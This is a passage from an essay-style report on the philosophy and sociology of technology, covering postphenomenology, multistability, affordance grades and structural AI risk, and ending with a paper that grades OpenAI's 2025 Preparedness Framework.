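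Bernward Joerges challenged the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He pointed out that the parkways were closed to buses and commercial vehicles anyway, and that travellers could reach the beach by other roads. The same year, Woolgar and Geoff Cooper described a timetable for buses to Jones Beach and compared the story to an urban legend. The historian Thomas Campanella partly revived it in 2017, when he found that the overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway had lower clearances than those on similar parkways nearby.

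Campanella's comparison bears on what Moses intended, not on what the bridges did. Joerges's evidence undermines the claim that they kept anyone away, because the ban would have kept buses off the parkways whatever the height of the bridges. The bridges would have begun to matter only if the state had lifted the ban. Someone who studied only the bridges would have known that a tall bus could not pass under them, but not whether this affected who went to the beach.

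Brey (2005) summarises Winner's bolder claim that nuclear plants, unlike solar energy, need centralised, hierarchical management to run properly. This claim is about what the technology requires and does not depend on a designer's motives, but it still assumes that the operators and the state want the plant to run safely.

### What a rereading can prove

Hutchby added no new facts about Ruth, and he noted that the published account does not say whether she tried the connector or only saw that nothing looked right. From the same record, he could show that Grint and Woolgar's explanation was incomplete, and Bloomfield and colleagues could show the same of his. None of them could show how much each factor contributed, because the trial happened once, with one lead and one group of observers. The dispute over the bridges made more progress because the critics brought new evidence, such as the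 traffic rules and a timetable, that could have contradicted their argument.

Ruth's lead refutes the strong constructivist claim that interpretation settles what a machine can do. A more modest version is still defensible, because authority affected how Ruth understood the problem and whether she or the company took the blame. Hutchby is right that materials rule out some actions, but Linda's wheelchair suggests that the actions still possible don't depend on the object alone.

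Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use Woolgar's usability paper to argue that sociologists of technology should pay more attention to method. They recommend replacing "snap shot" studies with series of linked studies. The return visits to Jim and Linda are a small step in that direction and revealed changes that a single visit on installation day would have missed.

### Naming the setting

If affordances depend on settings and practices, so do the effects that people attribute to AI. A claim that AI will have some structural effect is incomplete unless it specifies the setting that sustains the effect. For example, Kulveit and colleagues predict that competition will put pressure on human oversight. That pressure depends on customers who choose by price and don't care who checked the work, and on laws that leave oversight optional.

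Banks in two countries might buy the same software for judging loan applications. In one country, a named officer must sign every refusal and the regulator audits the signatures, so a bank that dismissed its loan officers would risk its licence. In the other, a bank that dismissed them would have lower costs, and its rivals would soon feel pressure to do the same. Someone who examined only the software could not tell which country's banks would face that pressure.

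An effect can depend on its setting and still be widespread. Manufacturers can rely on sockets and literacy almost anywhere, and price competition may be nearly as common. Naming the setting makes a claim easier to test, because the effect should weaken where the setting is absent.

The technology can also change the setting. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that many people outside Europe and North America rest by squatting, while most people who grew up with chairs find the position painful to hold. Using chairs has made it harder for them to do without one. Similarly, if the banks in the second country dismiss their loan officers and the government introduces the signature rule ten years later, the banks may find few people who still know how to judge a loan.

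## Descriptions of use: how technologies shape perception and action

Latham learned what had become of Linda's computer by going back to look. Postphenomenologists also rely on close description of how the world appears to a person using a particular thing, and what that person then does. Don Ihde, the American philosopher who founded the school, named it in 1993 after working this way for two decades. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, traces the method to phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, and to the pragmatism of John Dewey. Dewey pictured people as living creatures coping with an environment, whereas earlier philosophers had pictured a mind looking out at objects.

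Ihde's followers distrust general claims about "technology". They choose one device, study its use through cases, and then ask how it changes people's knowledge, ethics or politics. The quality of the cases varies. Ritter repeats a warning from two other philosophers that a case study without a clearly defined method is only "impressionistic".

Many of these studies start from Martin Heidegger's observation that someone driving a nail attends to the nail and notices the hammer only when it breaks. Peter-Paul Verbeek's *Materializing Morality* (2006) begins its account of technological mediation with this observation and argues that a tool is not a neutral intermediary even when its user has stopped noticing it.

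### Ihde's four relations

Ihde distinguished four ways a technology can be part of someone's experience. The everyday examples below are common in this literature, and the AI examples apply the same distinctions.

| Relation | What the person does | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Perceives through the technology and hardly notices it | Glasses | A hearing aid that uses a trained model to separate speech from noise |
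| Hermeneutic | Reads the technology and interprets what it shows | Thermometer | A screen showing the estimated chance that a borrower will default |
| Alterity | Deals with the technology as if with another party | Cash machine | A chatbot |
| Background | Lives with its effects without attending to it | Air conditioning | A filter that removes suspected spam before anyone opens the inbox |

"Hermeneutic" means concerned with interpretation. A thermometer's user has to know what the number means, because the thermometer does not make anyone feel cold. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity, gives the dashboard as another example.

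Systems built on language models move between rows of the table. According to *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026), each exchange with such a system determines what the computer is at that moment, whether a calculator, a simulator, a collaborator or a messenger. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain her lease first reads the answer as a report on the lease, which is a hermeneutic relation. When she starts arguing with the chatbot about clause 9, the relation becomes one of alterity.

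The hermeneutic relation also changes. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) uses the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom's term "double mediation" for cases where people perceive a world that a machine has already interpreted. Someone reading a thermometer interprets the reading herself, while the tenant has to interpret a machine's interpretation of her lease.

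### Perception, scripts and the speed bump

Verbeek divides mediation into two sides. On the side of perception, he follows Ihde in holding that a technology always amplifies some aspects of reality and reduces others. An infrared camera, for example, hides most of what the naked eye sees of a tree but lets the viewer tell whether the tree is healthy.

His account of action comes from Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, two French scholars of science and technology. In 1992 they introduced the idea that artefacts carry "scripts", which prescribe what users should do. A plastic coffee cup has the script "throw me away after use", since it would not survive repeated washing. Designers build many scripts into artefacts deliberately, which Latour called delegation. A town that builds a speed bump delegates to it the job of slowing drivers down, and the bump works even when no police officer is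 there.

A traffic sign slows drivers because of what it means, whereas a speed bump slows them because it can damage their shock absorbers. Latour adds that the bump changes the driver's goal from not endangering people to protecting her suspension, as a University of Twente course on FutureLearn explains. In this report's terms, the bump changes each driver's incentives by making speeding risk damage to her car, and it would do so even if she were the only driver in town.

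Scripts don't dictate behaviour. Akrich's essay rejects both simple technological determinism and social constructivism, in a passage quoted in Hertz's (2006) reading notes, *Akrich, Madeline (1992)*. *Theory and Description*, a book chapter on Latour, compares scripts to film scripts, which need a performance and leave room for interpretation.

Verbeek says that technologies invite some actions and inhibit others, a weaker claim than that they prescribe actions. Three sources contribute to this influence. Designers build their intentions into a technology. Users interpret it and may put it to a use nobody planned, which Ihde called multistability. Some effects emerge even when everyone uses the technology as intended. For example, designers made revolving doors to let people in and keep draughts out, but the doors also kept out people in wheelchairs.

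### An ultrasound scan and a ranked list

Verbeek's best-known case is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shapes perception by amplifying whatever it can measure. It can easily measure the thickness of the fetus's neck at the nape, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, so the fetus appears to its parents in terms of health and disease. In later work, Verbeek added that the fetus also appears as a being separate from the woman carrying it. The scan reduces her side of the pregnancy, such as the movements that only she can feel.

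In terms of action, the scan invites parents to find out more and to decide. If the measurement suggests a raised risk, they may consider further tests and perhaps an abortion. The scan inhibits waiting without knowing, which used to be the only possibility. Parents can still decline it, but declining is itself a choice about something that earlier parents regarded as fate.

Verbeek infers this from what a scan displays. He reports no interviews with parents and no figures on what they decided. The case is good evidence that the scan gives people new options, but it can't show how many parents would act differently without a scan.

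The same analysis applies to an AI system that ranks and summarises. Suppose a recruiter has 200 job applications, and software ranks them and writes three lines about each. The software amplifies what it can compare across applicants, such as qualifications and years of experience. It reduces what is particular to one applicant, such as a covering letter that explains a two-year gap. The ranking also amplifies small differences. The tenth and eleventh applicants may have scores of 0.71 and 0.70, but if the screen shows ten names, the recruiter sees only the tenth. The list invites her to call the applicants at the top and inhibits her from opening application 140, although it is still one click away.

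An infrared picture looks so unlike a tree that nobody mistakes it for the whole tree, but a fluent summary reads like a complete account. The recruiter can find out what it omits only by reading the application, which the summary was meant to spare her.

Rosenberger (2024), in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, describes an analysis by Bas de Boer and Olya Kudina of machine learning in medical diagnosis. They expect that doctors may come to favour the kinds of data an algorithm can take in, and that the meaning of medical responsibility may shift as doctors hand duties over to software. They base these predictions on theory and present them as possibilities.

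### Surroundings that act on people

In each of these cases, someone uses a device, but Verbeek came to think that Ihde's list missed technologies that merge with the body or the surroundings. FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation* describes three more relations. In fusion, the technology becomes part of the body, as a cochlear implant does. In augmentation, it adds a layer of information to what a person sees, as smart glasses do. In immersion, the surroundings sense people and respond to them. For example, a mirror designed for doctors' waiting rooms uses face recognition and a patient's medical record to show how the patient will look in five years if they keep smoking.

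In 2019 Verbeek and two colleagues introduced the term "technological environmentality" for the condition of living among such systems. Until then, the theory had placed technology between a person and the world. They argued that sensors and software now merge with the world, mostly unnoticed, while still being directed at people. They compared such surroundings to water, which shapes how fish relate to everything else without being a tool they use.

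Their main example is a home for people with Alzheimer's disease where the residents' clothes contain chips. The doors open or stay shut depending on who approaches, so residents can move about but cannot wander off. The system affects residents directly by letting them through or stopping them, and indirectly by influencing whom they meet and what they do together.

This extension appears to bring the theory close to structural risk because both concern a changed environment, but "environment" has a different meaning in each literature. In accounts of structural risk, an actor's environment consists largely of what other actors do and are likely to do next. The doors in the home, by contrast, respond to each resident's chip, whatever the other residents do.

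Another of their examples, traffic systems that detect congestion and direct cars around it, comes closer. The advice one driver receives depends on where the others are. If such a system sends 300 extra cars an hour down a quiet street, residents suffer the noise even if they don't drive. A description of the driver's experience would include the quick journey but not the noise.

### Objections and replies

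Ritter thinks the trouble starts with the choice of what to describe. Postphenomenologists avoid defining technology because they fear a definition would treat it as a single force with a will of its own. But without a concept of what makes technology matter, they can't justify studying one device and not another. The newest devices aren't necessarily the most important, and nobody knows which have the largest effects before analysing them. This is a practical difficulty for AI. Chatbots have millions of users whom a philosopher can observe, while software that sets insurance premiums has few users but affects everyone who buys a policy.

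He also objects that studies of use miss people who are not using the technology. Someone who never boards an aeroplane still lives in a world that people can fly across. Users and devices are never isolated either, since people belong to societies and devices belong to larger technical systems. He is less convincing when he complains that diagrams of these relations never show an arrow from the technology to the person. This is true of Ihde's four relations, but FutureLearn's diagram of immersion has a two-way arrow.

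Philosophers who stay closer to Heidegger make a more basic objection, that Ihde misread him. Heidegger held that the essence of modern technology is Enframing, a way in which everything shows up as a resource to be used, so that a forest appears as potential firewood. Ihde rejected this because it yields the same analysis of a musical instrument and of genetic engineering. The critics reply that Enframing is a way in which people already encounter things, not a feature that devices share, and that Ihde illustrates it when he dismisses Heidegger's analysis as useless.

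Ihde's critics have a point about the standard he applied. But Heidegger's Enframing is supposed to characterise the whole modern age, so it can't explain why banks in one country dismiss their loan officers while banks in another keep them.

*Beyond the means?* (2025) argues that rejecting Heidegger's idea that technology has an essence also undermines Ihde and Verbeek's claims about how technology ought to be. On this view, mediation theory still treats technologies as mere instruments, which is the idea it set out to replace.

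Verbeek's *Materializing Morality* defends the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis, who proposed delegating moral tasks to things, such as having a showerhead save water. Achterhuis's critics said that steering people through objects attacks their freedom and lets engineers settle what politicians should debate. Verbeek replies that laws limit freedom too, and that few people object to the law against murder. He argues that technologies influence behaviour anyway, so ignoring the influence leaves it to designers alone. He would bring users, companies and pressure groups together during design to anticipate how a technology will shape perception and action.

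This procedure fairly answers the worry about engineers, but it settles only who decides, not what would be a good decision. We can know that a scan makes parents responsible for their child's health without knowing whether they should bear that responsibility. A theory of mediation could probably borrow a standard from elsewhere in ethics without adopting Heidegger's view of technology.

Rosenberger replies to the critics by claiming less for the theory. He writes that many of its practitioners don't see it as a theory of everything, and that it contains no account of democracy, rights or capitalism. These practitioners combine it with theories that cover those subjects.

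Rosenberger's own study of frog dissection in North American schools shows that designers of computer simulations imitate the dead frog, down to a digital scalpel, because dissecting one is the established way to learn anatomy. Laws that let pupils opt out treat every other method as a mere "alternative", so a child must either take part or become a conscientious objector. Rosenberger had to bring in the curriculum and the law because a description of a pupil with a scalpel would not have revealed this.

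### From one user to many

Descriptions of use are strongest on the situation link. The ultrasound and recruitment cases show, in more detail than a list of functions could, what a person can now see and do and what has dropped out of view. Such descriptions cover the action link only in part. A researcher may see five recruiters all stop at the tenth name, but she would need a comparison to tell whether they would have read further without the software.

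Critics have long faulted the approach on the aggregation link, saying that it neglects the structural and collective side of technology. David Kaplan warned that it risked being "naïve to power". Longo and Kudina dispute the criticism, using the example of people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. These users edit the description, argue with it, post it and see how others react. Longo and Kudina argue that private use is therefore already public, and that over time such uses "sediment into shared standards of appearance".

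The term "sedimentation" names the result of aggregation, but the steps that lead to it still need an explanation. If job-seekers start posting polished profiles written by a chatbot, whether a plain profile then looks careless depends on how many people post polished ones, who reads them, and whether employers prefer them or learn to discount them. Interviews with the people who post can suggest such a change, but showing it would require following the employers and the people who still write their own profiles.

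Descriptions of use can reveal more when the people described keep track of one another. Longo and Kudina mention drivers who develop tactics for gaming the surge pricing of ride-hailing apps without seeing the algorithm. If enough drivers in an area log off together, the app registers a shortage and raises the fare. The drivers know that each one's gain depends on what the others do, so a researcher who records how they plan a log-off is also describing an incentive. Firms that compete on price also watch one another, but few would let a researcher observe their planning.

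## Comparing uses: can the effects of AI be reinterpreted?

Ride-hailing drivers who log off together to raise fares are using the app's pricing in a way its makers did not plan. Postphenomenologists call a technology multistable when it can have several stable uses or meanings, and call each of these a stability. No technology has unlimited stabilities. People can eat, sleep or stage a fencing match on a table, but they can't boil water with it.

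If AI systems are multistable, their effects on society may depend on which uses people settle on, and people who dislike an effect might be able to choose another use. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people would not have this choice, because competition would push firms and states to hand their decisions to machines.

### Bows, sardine cans and benches

Ihde adapted his method from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl imagined an object in many variations to find what stayed the same, which he took to be its essence. Ihde also compared variations, but he found several stable patterns. All bows use a taut string to shoot an arrow, for example, but archers in different cultures built them differently and learned to draw them differently. In New Guinea in the 1930s, Australian gold prospectors left sardine cans behind, and local people wore them on their foreheads as ornaments.

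The archers changed the object to suit themselves, while the New Guineans gave the same object a new meaning. Most users of commercial chatbots are closer to the New Guineans, since they can't rebuild the model but can decide what to do with it.

Rosenberger added a second step, in which the researcher compares the stabilities to find out what keeps each one in place. He applied it to public benches. For most people a bench is a seat, but for someone without a home it can be a bed. Some cities have added armrests or seat dividers, which let people sit but stop them from lying down. In 2017 Seattle went further and installed eighteen tightly spaced bicycle racks under an overpass where people had been camping.

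Rosenberger calls the most common use of a technology its dominant stability, and he thinks we should ask for whom it is dominant, and over whom. A commuter who only ever sits on the bench may think of the armrest as a convenience, but it also prevents people from sleeping there. Rosenberger calls this alteration a "closure" of the other use. Closing a use takes effort, which suggests that sitting did not prevail just because of the bench's shape. Closures can also be reversed, and activists have removed some of these features.

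### What the analyst holds fixed

The philosopher Kyle Whyte distinguishes two kinds of multistability. Imaginative multistability concerns how many stable ways there are to see or handle an object. Anyone can test a claim about it, for example by looking at one of Ihde's examples, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Practical multistability concerns the uses of a technology within a practice, such as how laboratory staff use microscopes to examine patients' cells. An outsider who describes these uses usually lacks the training to confirm that she has understood them.

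Whyte also points out that analysts choose what to hold constant, which he calls the pivot. Rosenberger held the bench constant and varied its uses. In a study of laptops in education, Jesper Aagaard held the classroom constant and compared how different uses of a laptop affected it.

The effects of AI can look open or fixed depending on the pivot, which is what the researcher holds constant. If she holds a chatbot constant and asks what people could do with it, she will find dozens of uses, and its effects will seem open. If she holds the translation trade constant and asks which uses of chatbots let an agency stay in business, she may find only two or three. Both findings can be true. Claims about structural risk are usually about the trade, so a long list of possible uses does not refute them.

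### Why one use prevails

Bas de Boer argues that listing stabilities does not explain why some of them dominate. He looks for an explanation in the work of Gibson, who defines an animal's niche as the set of affordances that suits its way of living. For example, a desk offers an adult somewhere to write and a small child somewhere to hide. Human surroundings also include places such as courtrooms and cafés, where people expect particular behaviour.

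De Boer combines this with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a "form of life", meaning a community's regular ways of doing things and its sense of what counts as doing them well. An academic doesn't fence on her desk because fencing wouldn't help with anything she is trying to do there. A fencer might be tempted to use the same desk as a stage. Individuals still vary, and the academic may well sleep on her desk after a bad night.

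The theory also corrects the usual account of the speed bump. De Boer takes up Alberto Romele's point that a bump slows drivers only where law and custom keep them from removing it.

De Boer concludes that existing forms of life limit how disruptive a new technology can be. Aagaard's interviews challenge this view, because students told him they drifted onto social media in class even though they knew it harmed their learning. De Boer replies that the students still recognised the norm, but recognising it didn't keep them off social media.

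A bigger problem is that norms can change in response to a technology. In the accounting firm with the work phones, nobody expected evening replies until enough people had sent them. De Boer says he has not addressed how technologies help to establish new norms. His theory can explain why an office uses a chatbot in a certain way today, but structural risk is largely about how the office's expectations change.

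### Three uses of one AI system

A case from music shows how far people can reinterpret an AI system when they control its surroundings. In *Exploring Situated Stabilities of a Rhythm Generation System through Variational Cross-Examination*, Kotowski, Evans and colleagues (2025) compared three uses of GrooveTransformer, a drum pattern generator they had developed.

At one concert, the program accompanied the musician Raül Refree on drums while he improvised on a keyboard. He wanted it to lead him to play things he wouldn't have played alone, but it could not anticipate what he would play, and he felt that he was conducting it. At a later concert in a historic chapel, a second performer controlled the program, and other software turned its rhythms into notes for small organs. The team had not planned this version when they began. The third version was a hardware module for modular synthesizers,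 where its rhythms could control almost any other part of the instrument.

All three uses relied on the same trained model. It had learned from ten drummers who played almost entirely in four-four time, and the rhythms it produced for the organs still reflected this. The musicians changed nearly everything else. But they were studying their own system, and they could add a performer or a program when they disliked the result. They also had no rivals who would take their audience if the organ version was slower to prepare.

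A college is a less forgiving setting for a chatbot. Suppose 300 history students have the same one. Ana uses it as an examiner, having it question her about a draft she has written until she can defend it. Ben uses it as a ghostwriter, typing in the essay title and submitting the answer. Chloe uses it as a librarian, asking which books on her topic are on the shelf.

*Chloe's use* fails for a technical reason. The chatbot isn't connected to the library's catalogue, so it can name plausible books but can't check whether they are on the shelf. Thinking of the chatbot differently won't help her, but a programmer could remove the limit by connecting it to the catalogue.

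*Ben's use* depends on the provider, which could train or instruct the chatbot to refuse to write whole essays. This would work like the armrest on the bench, though Ben might get around it by asking for one paragraph at a time. The provider can block or restore a use for every customer with a single update, whereas a city has to alter its benches one by one.

*Ana's use* is technically possible and nobody has forbidden it. But suppose the college grades students against one another, and 200 of them submit ghostwritten essays that read better than hers. She has worked for eight hours and gets a lower mark. The other students' choices have put her at a disadvantage, and redesigning the chatbot as a better examiner would not change that. If the college replaced the essay with a short oral exam, her use would lead to the better mark.

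Ihde's account of multistability relied on materials to explain why some uses are impossible. *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* (2025) points out that this is a problem for understanding ChatGPT, which runs on phones and computers that people already owned. Kotowski and colleagues count software settings, interfaces and behaviour learned from data as "quasi-material" limits. These limits cover Chloe's and Ben's cases, but not a grading curve, which is neither material nor quasi-material.

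Language models also make it harder to say what the stabilities are. According to *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, the uses of such a system take shape only during the conversation. Rosenberger cites Heather Wiltse's term "multi-instability" for devices that change as they adapt to users, such as voice systems that adjust to a person's speech. If Ben's chatbot adapts to his preference for finished essays, it may start offering them when he only asks for an outline. The analyst then has no constant object to use as a pivot. This flexibility gives Ana more ways to study, but it doesn't raise her mark.

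### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the scenarios of gradual catastrophe leave out responses like the oral exam. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he examines the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Both include feedback loops, but he says every loop reinforces the danger, so in these scenarios society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

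He argues that the course of events could change because people act on how they interpret AI, not only on its objective effects. Shared interpretations give groups goals and identities to organise around, and their opponents organise in turn. He imagines workers whose livelihoods depend on AI companies becoming "AI-loyalists", in conflict with people who have lost their jobs to AI. He expects countries' paths to diverge because their laws and institutions differ. People may even react before the technology they fear arrives. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI development transforms society.

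Jedlička's historical evidence includes the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. He also cites recent union campaigns for rules on AI, such as that of the Writers Guild of America in 2023. These cases are good evidence that people resist new technology but poor evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička, who offers the historical cases as illustrations rather than predictions, acknowledges that the machine-breaking often had little lasting direct impact and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

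One of his own examples shows that reinterpretation can also reinforce a danger. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, managers who believe every rival will soon replace its staff with AI may rush to do so first.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance to some extent. As Jedlička notes, they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt. The disagreement is therefore over whether resistance would work. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will reduce this need. Jedlička replies in part that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier generations. This advantage will probably be greatest while employers still depend on their skills, so the timing of resistance matters.

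### When rivals set the terms

Competition can rule out a way of using AI even when no one opposes it. A translation agency that prefers to use chatbots only to check its translators' work may lose its clients to one that sells raw machine output at a third of the price. If the clients care only about price, the owner's interpretation of the technology makes no difference. The formal models of competing firms describe the conditions under which this happens.

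Jedlička's discussion of "lock-in", in which a choice becomes hard to reverse, partly supports this view. He notes that lock-in often owes less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. In the 1840s, British railway companies used tracks of different widths, or gauges. A company gains little from a gauge that its neighbours' trains can't use, however good it is, so any one company would have found it difficult to choose differently. Parliament could still decide the outcome, and it settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846.

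Competition also leaves some trades more room than others to choose how they use AI. A law firm may pay extra for translations that a named person has checked, and an agency can build a business on such clients. Public libraries do not go bankrupt when they decline to automate their enquiry desks, although a council looking for savings may still press them to. Collective agreements can help too. If one film studio promises not to replace its writers with AI, its rivals may undercut it, but if all the major studios make the same promise, none can undercut the others in this way.

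Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Jedlička expects the European Union's rules and social protections to soften the effects of AI on workers. That is plausible for nursing homes, which compete locally. But a European software company competes with American and Chinese ones, and a rule that raises costs only for the European company may shift the work abroad.

Part of the pressure to adopt AI may come from beliefs about what rivals are doing. If translation agencies keep replacing translators with AI even though those that have done so earn no more than the rest, managers may be acting on such beliefs, and better information could relieve the pressure. But if the agencies that keep their translators are losing clients, information alone won't help them.

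### Telling a fixed effect from an open one

A chatbot always has other possible uses, so finding one is weak evidence that an effect is open to reinterpretation. It matters more whether people who adopt another use can sustain it.

Suppose a country has forty translation agencies. Thirty start selling machine translations, and ten keep their human translators. Five years later, three of the thirty have closed. If eight of the ten have closed too, a single agency probably can't keep its translators and stay in business, unless those ten were already struggling. If only one of the ten has closed, the failure rate is 10% in both groups, and using human translators looks sustainable.

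Even if eight agencies have closed, the remaining ones might be able to change the outcome together. They could agree with the translators' union that a person will check every legal document. If they rehire translators and the arrangement lasts, the effect was fixed only for agencies acting alone. If clients send their documents abroad instead, the effect is also fixed at the national level, though an international agreement might change it.

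Researchers can also compare countries where translation agencies have the same software and face similar competition. If the trade ends up much the same despite different laws and customs, the effect is likely to be fixed, while lasting differences suggest that it is open to reinterpretation. Researchers would have to follow the agencies for long enough, because an agency that still employs translators after two years may be relying on contracts it signed before the software improved.

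## Grading designs and policies from request to refuse

An armrest in the middle of a bench stops people from lying down, but they can ignore a sign asking them not to. Someone who records only whether a bench affords sleeping would miss the sign's effect. The sociologist Jenny Davis met the same problem when a student asked her how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around a property. Both mark a boundary, but anyone can step over a rope. Davis sketched an answer in 2015 on the blog site The Society Pages.

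Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, expanded the sketch into a framework. They accepted three criticisms of the concept: its definitions were confused, writers treated artefacts as either affording an action or not, and writers paid too little attention to differences between users. The framework replaces the yes-or-no question with six grades and deals with differences between users through three conditions. Franchak and Adolph also rejected a yes-or-no line, but their curves give a person's chance of getting through a doorway, whereas Davis's grades describe how hard a design pushes someone who could act in several ways.

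### Six grades

The grades, which Davis calls "mechanisms", are degrees of pressure, not steps in a causal chain. Names such as "request" and "refuse" are shorthand for how a design makes an action easier, harder, compulsory or impossible, though they make artefacts sound as if they had wishes.

An artefact makes requests and demands before the user has tried anything. In 2015 Facebook requested a profile picture, which people could sign up without, but demanded that they select a gender. Encouraging, discouraging and refusing are responses to what the user tries to do, while allowing is neutral.

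Suppose a company adds an AI writing assistant to its email program. Whenever someone opens a customer's message, a drafted answer is already in the reply box. The features of this invented assistant cover all six grades:

| Grade | What it means | Feature of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The design points to an action that the user can easily skip | A finished draft appears in the reply box |
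| Demand | The user cannot continue without the action | She must tick "I have read this" before sending a draft |
| Encourage | The design makes what she tries easy and appealing | When she starts cutting a draft, the program offers a shorter one |
| Discourage | What she tries is possible but awkward | When she deletes a draft, another appears |
| Refuse | The design blocks what she tries | The program will not draft a letter of dismissal |
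| Allow | She can act without pressure either way | She can choose a formal or a friendly tone |

### The same assistant for three people

When Davis published her sketch, the commenter Nathan Jurgenson asked for whom a request is a request and not a demand. The three conditions address this question, and Davis defines them in an interview with Laddapong, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*. *Perception* is what a person knows about a technology's functions, and *dexterity* is that person's skill and capacity to operate it. *Cultural and institutional legitimacy* is how far other people and institutions support the person in using it.

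At the company with the writing assistant, Priya started two weeks ago, Colin manages a department, and Sam is a contractor whose account has no licence for the assistant.

| | Priya | Colin | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Does not know that she can switch the drafts off | Found the setting on the first day | Has heard about the assistant from colleagues |
| Dexterity | Is still learning how the company writes to customers | Has written such letters for 15 years | Writes well but cannot open the program |
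| Legitimacy | Her supervisor counts her replies, and nobody has told her that she may ignore the drafts | Nobody checks his letters | The company buys licences only for employees |
| Grade for sending a drafted reply | Request, close to a demand | Request | Refuse |

Priya could delete the draft and write her own reply, so strictly speaking the assistant only requests that she send it. But another draft would appear, her own version would take longer, and her daily count would fall. Colin ignores the same request by changing a setting. If Priya's supervisor showed her the setting and stopped counting, her situation would be closer to Colin's, with no change to the software.

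Sam's colleagues who use the assistant soon answer 40 messages a day, while he answers 25. A supervisor who compares the figures may not renew his contract, so Sam now has a reason to rush. This pressure is a spillover from his colleagues' use of the assistant. Sam's grade does not reflect it, because the grade has been "refuse" since the first day.

The legitimacy condition brings incentives into the framework because it includes what a person risks by not going along, but the framework takes those incentives as given. A researcher can use it to record that Priya's supervisor counts replies, but not to explain why he began to count them. In *How Artifacts Afford*, a summary of Davis's 2020 book of the same name, Kozlowska (2021) writes that the grades also operate between people and on norms and institutions. To show this for the company, a researcher would have to grade the assistant again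 for all three people after some months and trace what had changed.

### When the artefact is a trained model

Davis brought the concept to machine learning in *"Affordances" for Machine Learning*, a paper for a 2023 conference on fairness in computing. Kozlowska argues that AI needs this kind of analysis because people can use and interpret one system in many ways, its inputs and outputs keep changing, and even experts struggle to explain its results. A grader would have to assess the writing assistant again after every update, whereas she could assess a fence once.

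Machine learning adds another source of differences between people. The grades for the writing assistant differ because its users differ in knowledge, skill and standing, but a model that scores loan applicants sorts people itself. Two applicants with the same skills may fill in the same form, and the system may offer one a loan at once and refuse the other. A grader could not tell from the form alone which applicant faces a refusal, so she would need the model's decisions for many people.

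Davis told Laddapong that developers and regulators could use the framework in advance, for example to specify how a system will encourage autonomy and equity and to identify the groups to whom it will refuse them. This would give a regulator specific claims to check, provided that the developer has tested the system on those groups.

### Grading OpenAI's safety policy

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied the grades to version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Davis is one of the six authors, so the paper shows how she thinks her own framework can be applied to a policy, but it is not an independent test. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the document to explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI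 defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Coggins and colleagues first compared the risks that OpenAI evaluates with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They then graded individual clauses for three actors:

- OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates
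- the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff who recommend safeguards
- the Safety and Security Committee of the board

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Coggins and colleagues conclude that its policy demands no evaluations. It requests some evaluation in 3 of the 24 risk categories and some research in another 3, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. Even the three categories with requested evaluations are only partly covered. In the category for cyberattacks and weapons, for example, the policy requests no evaluation of lethal autonomous weapons.

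The 18 categories include the centralisation of power, rising inequality and the devaluation of human effort, which are close to what other writers call structural risks. OpenAI's criteria help explain why these are among the 18. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure the capability and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of workers' bargaining power would probably fail both tests. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, arguing that many of the challenges need systemic or societal solutions. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of its safety plan.

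The count of 18 is a weaker measure of OpenAI's safety work as a whole because, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge, the company tests its models for other problems, such as bias and hallucination, under other procedures. The count also gives every category the same weight, whether toxic content or mass-casualty weapons.

The previous version of OpenAI's policy rated capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" from version 2, explaining that those levels had played no operational part in the work. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the policy encourages the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm. They point out that OpenAI had already released o1 with medium ratings for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion.

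"Allows" seems a better grade than "encourages". Once OpenAI removed the label, the policy no longer required anything for such models, but it did not make releasing them more attractive. Customers and competitors create the pressure to release.

Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, makes all final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Coggins and colleagues conclude that the policy allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous capabilities, "especially if other developers do so."

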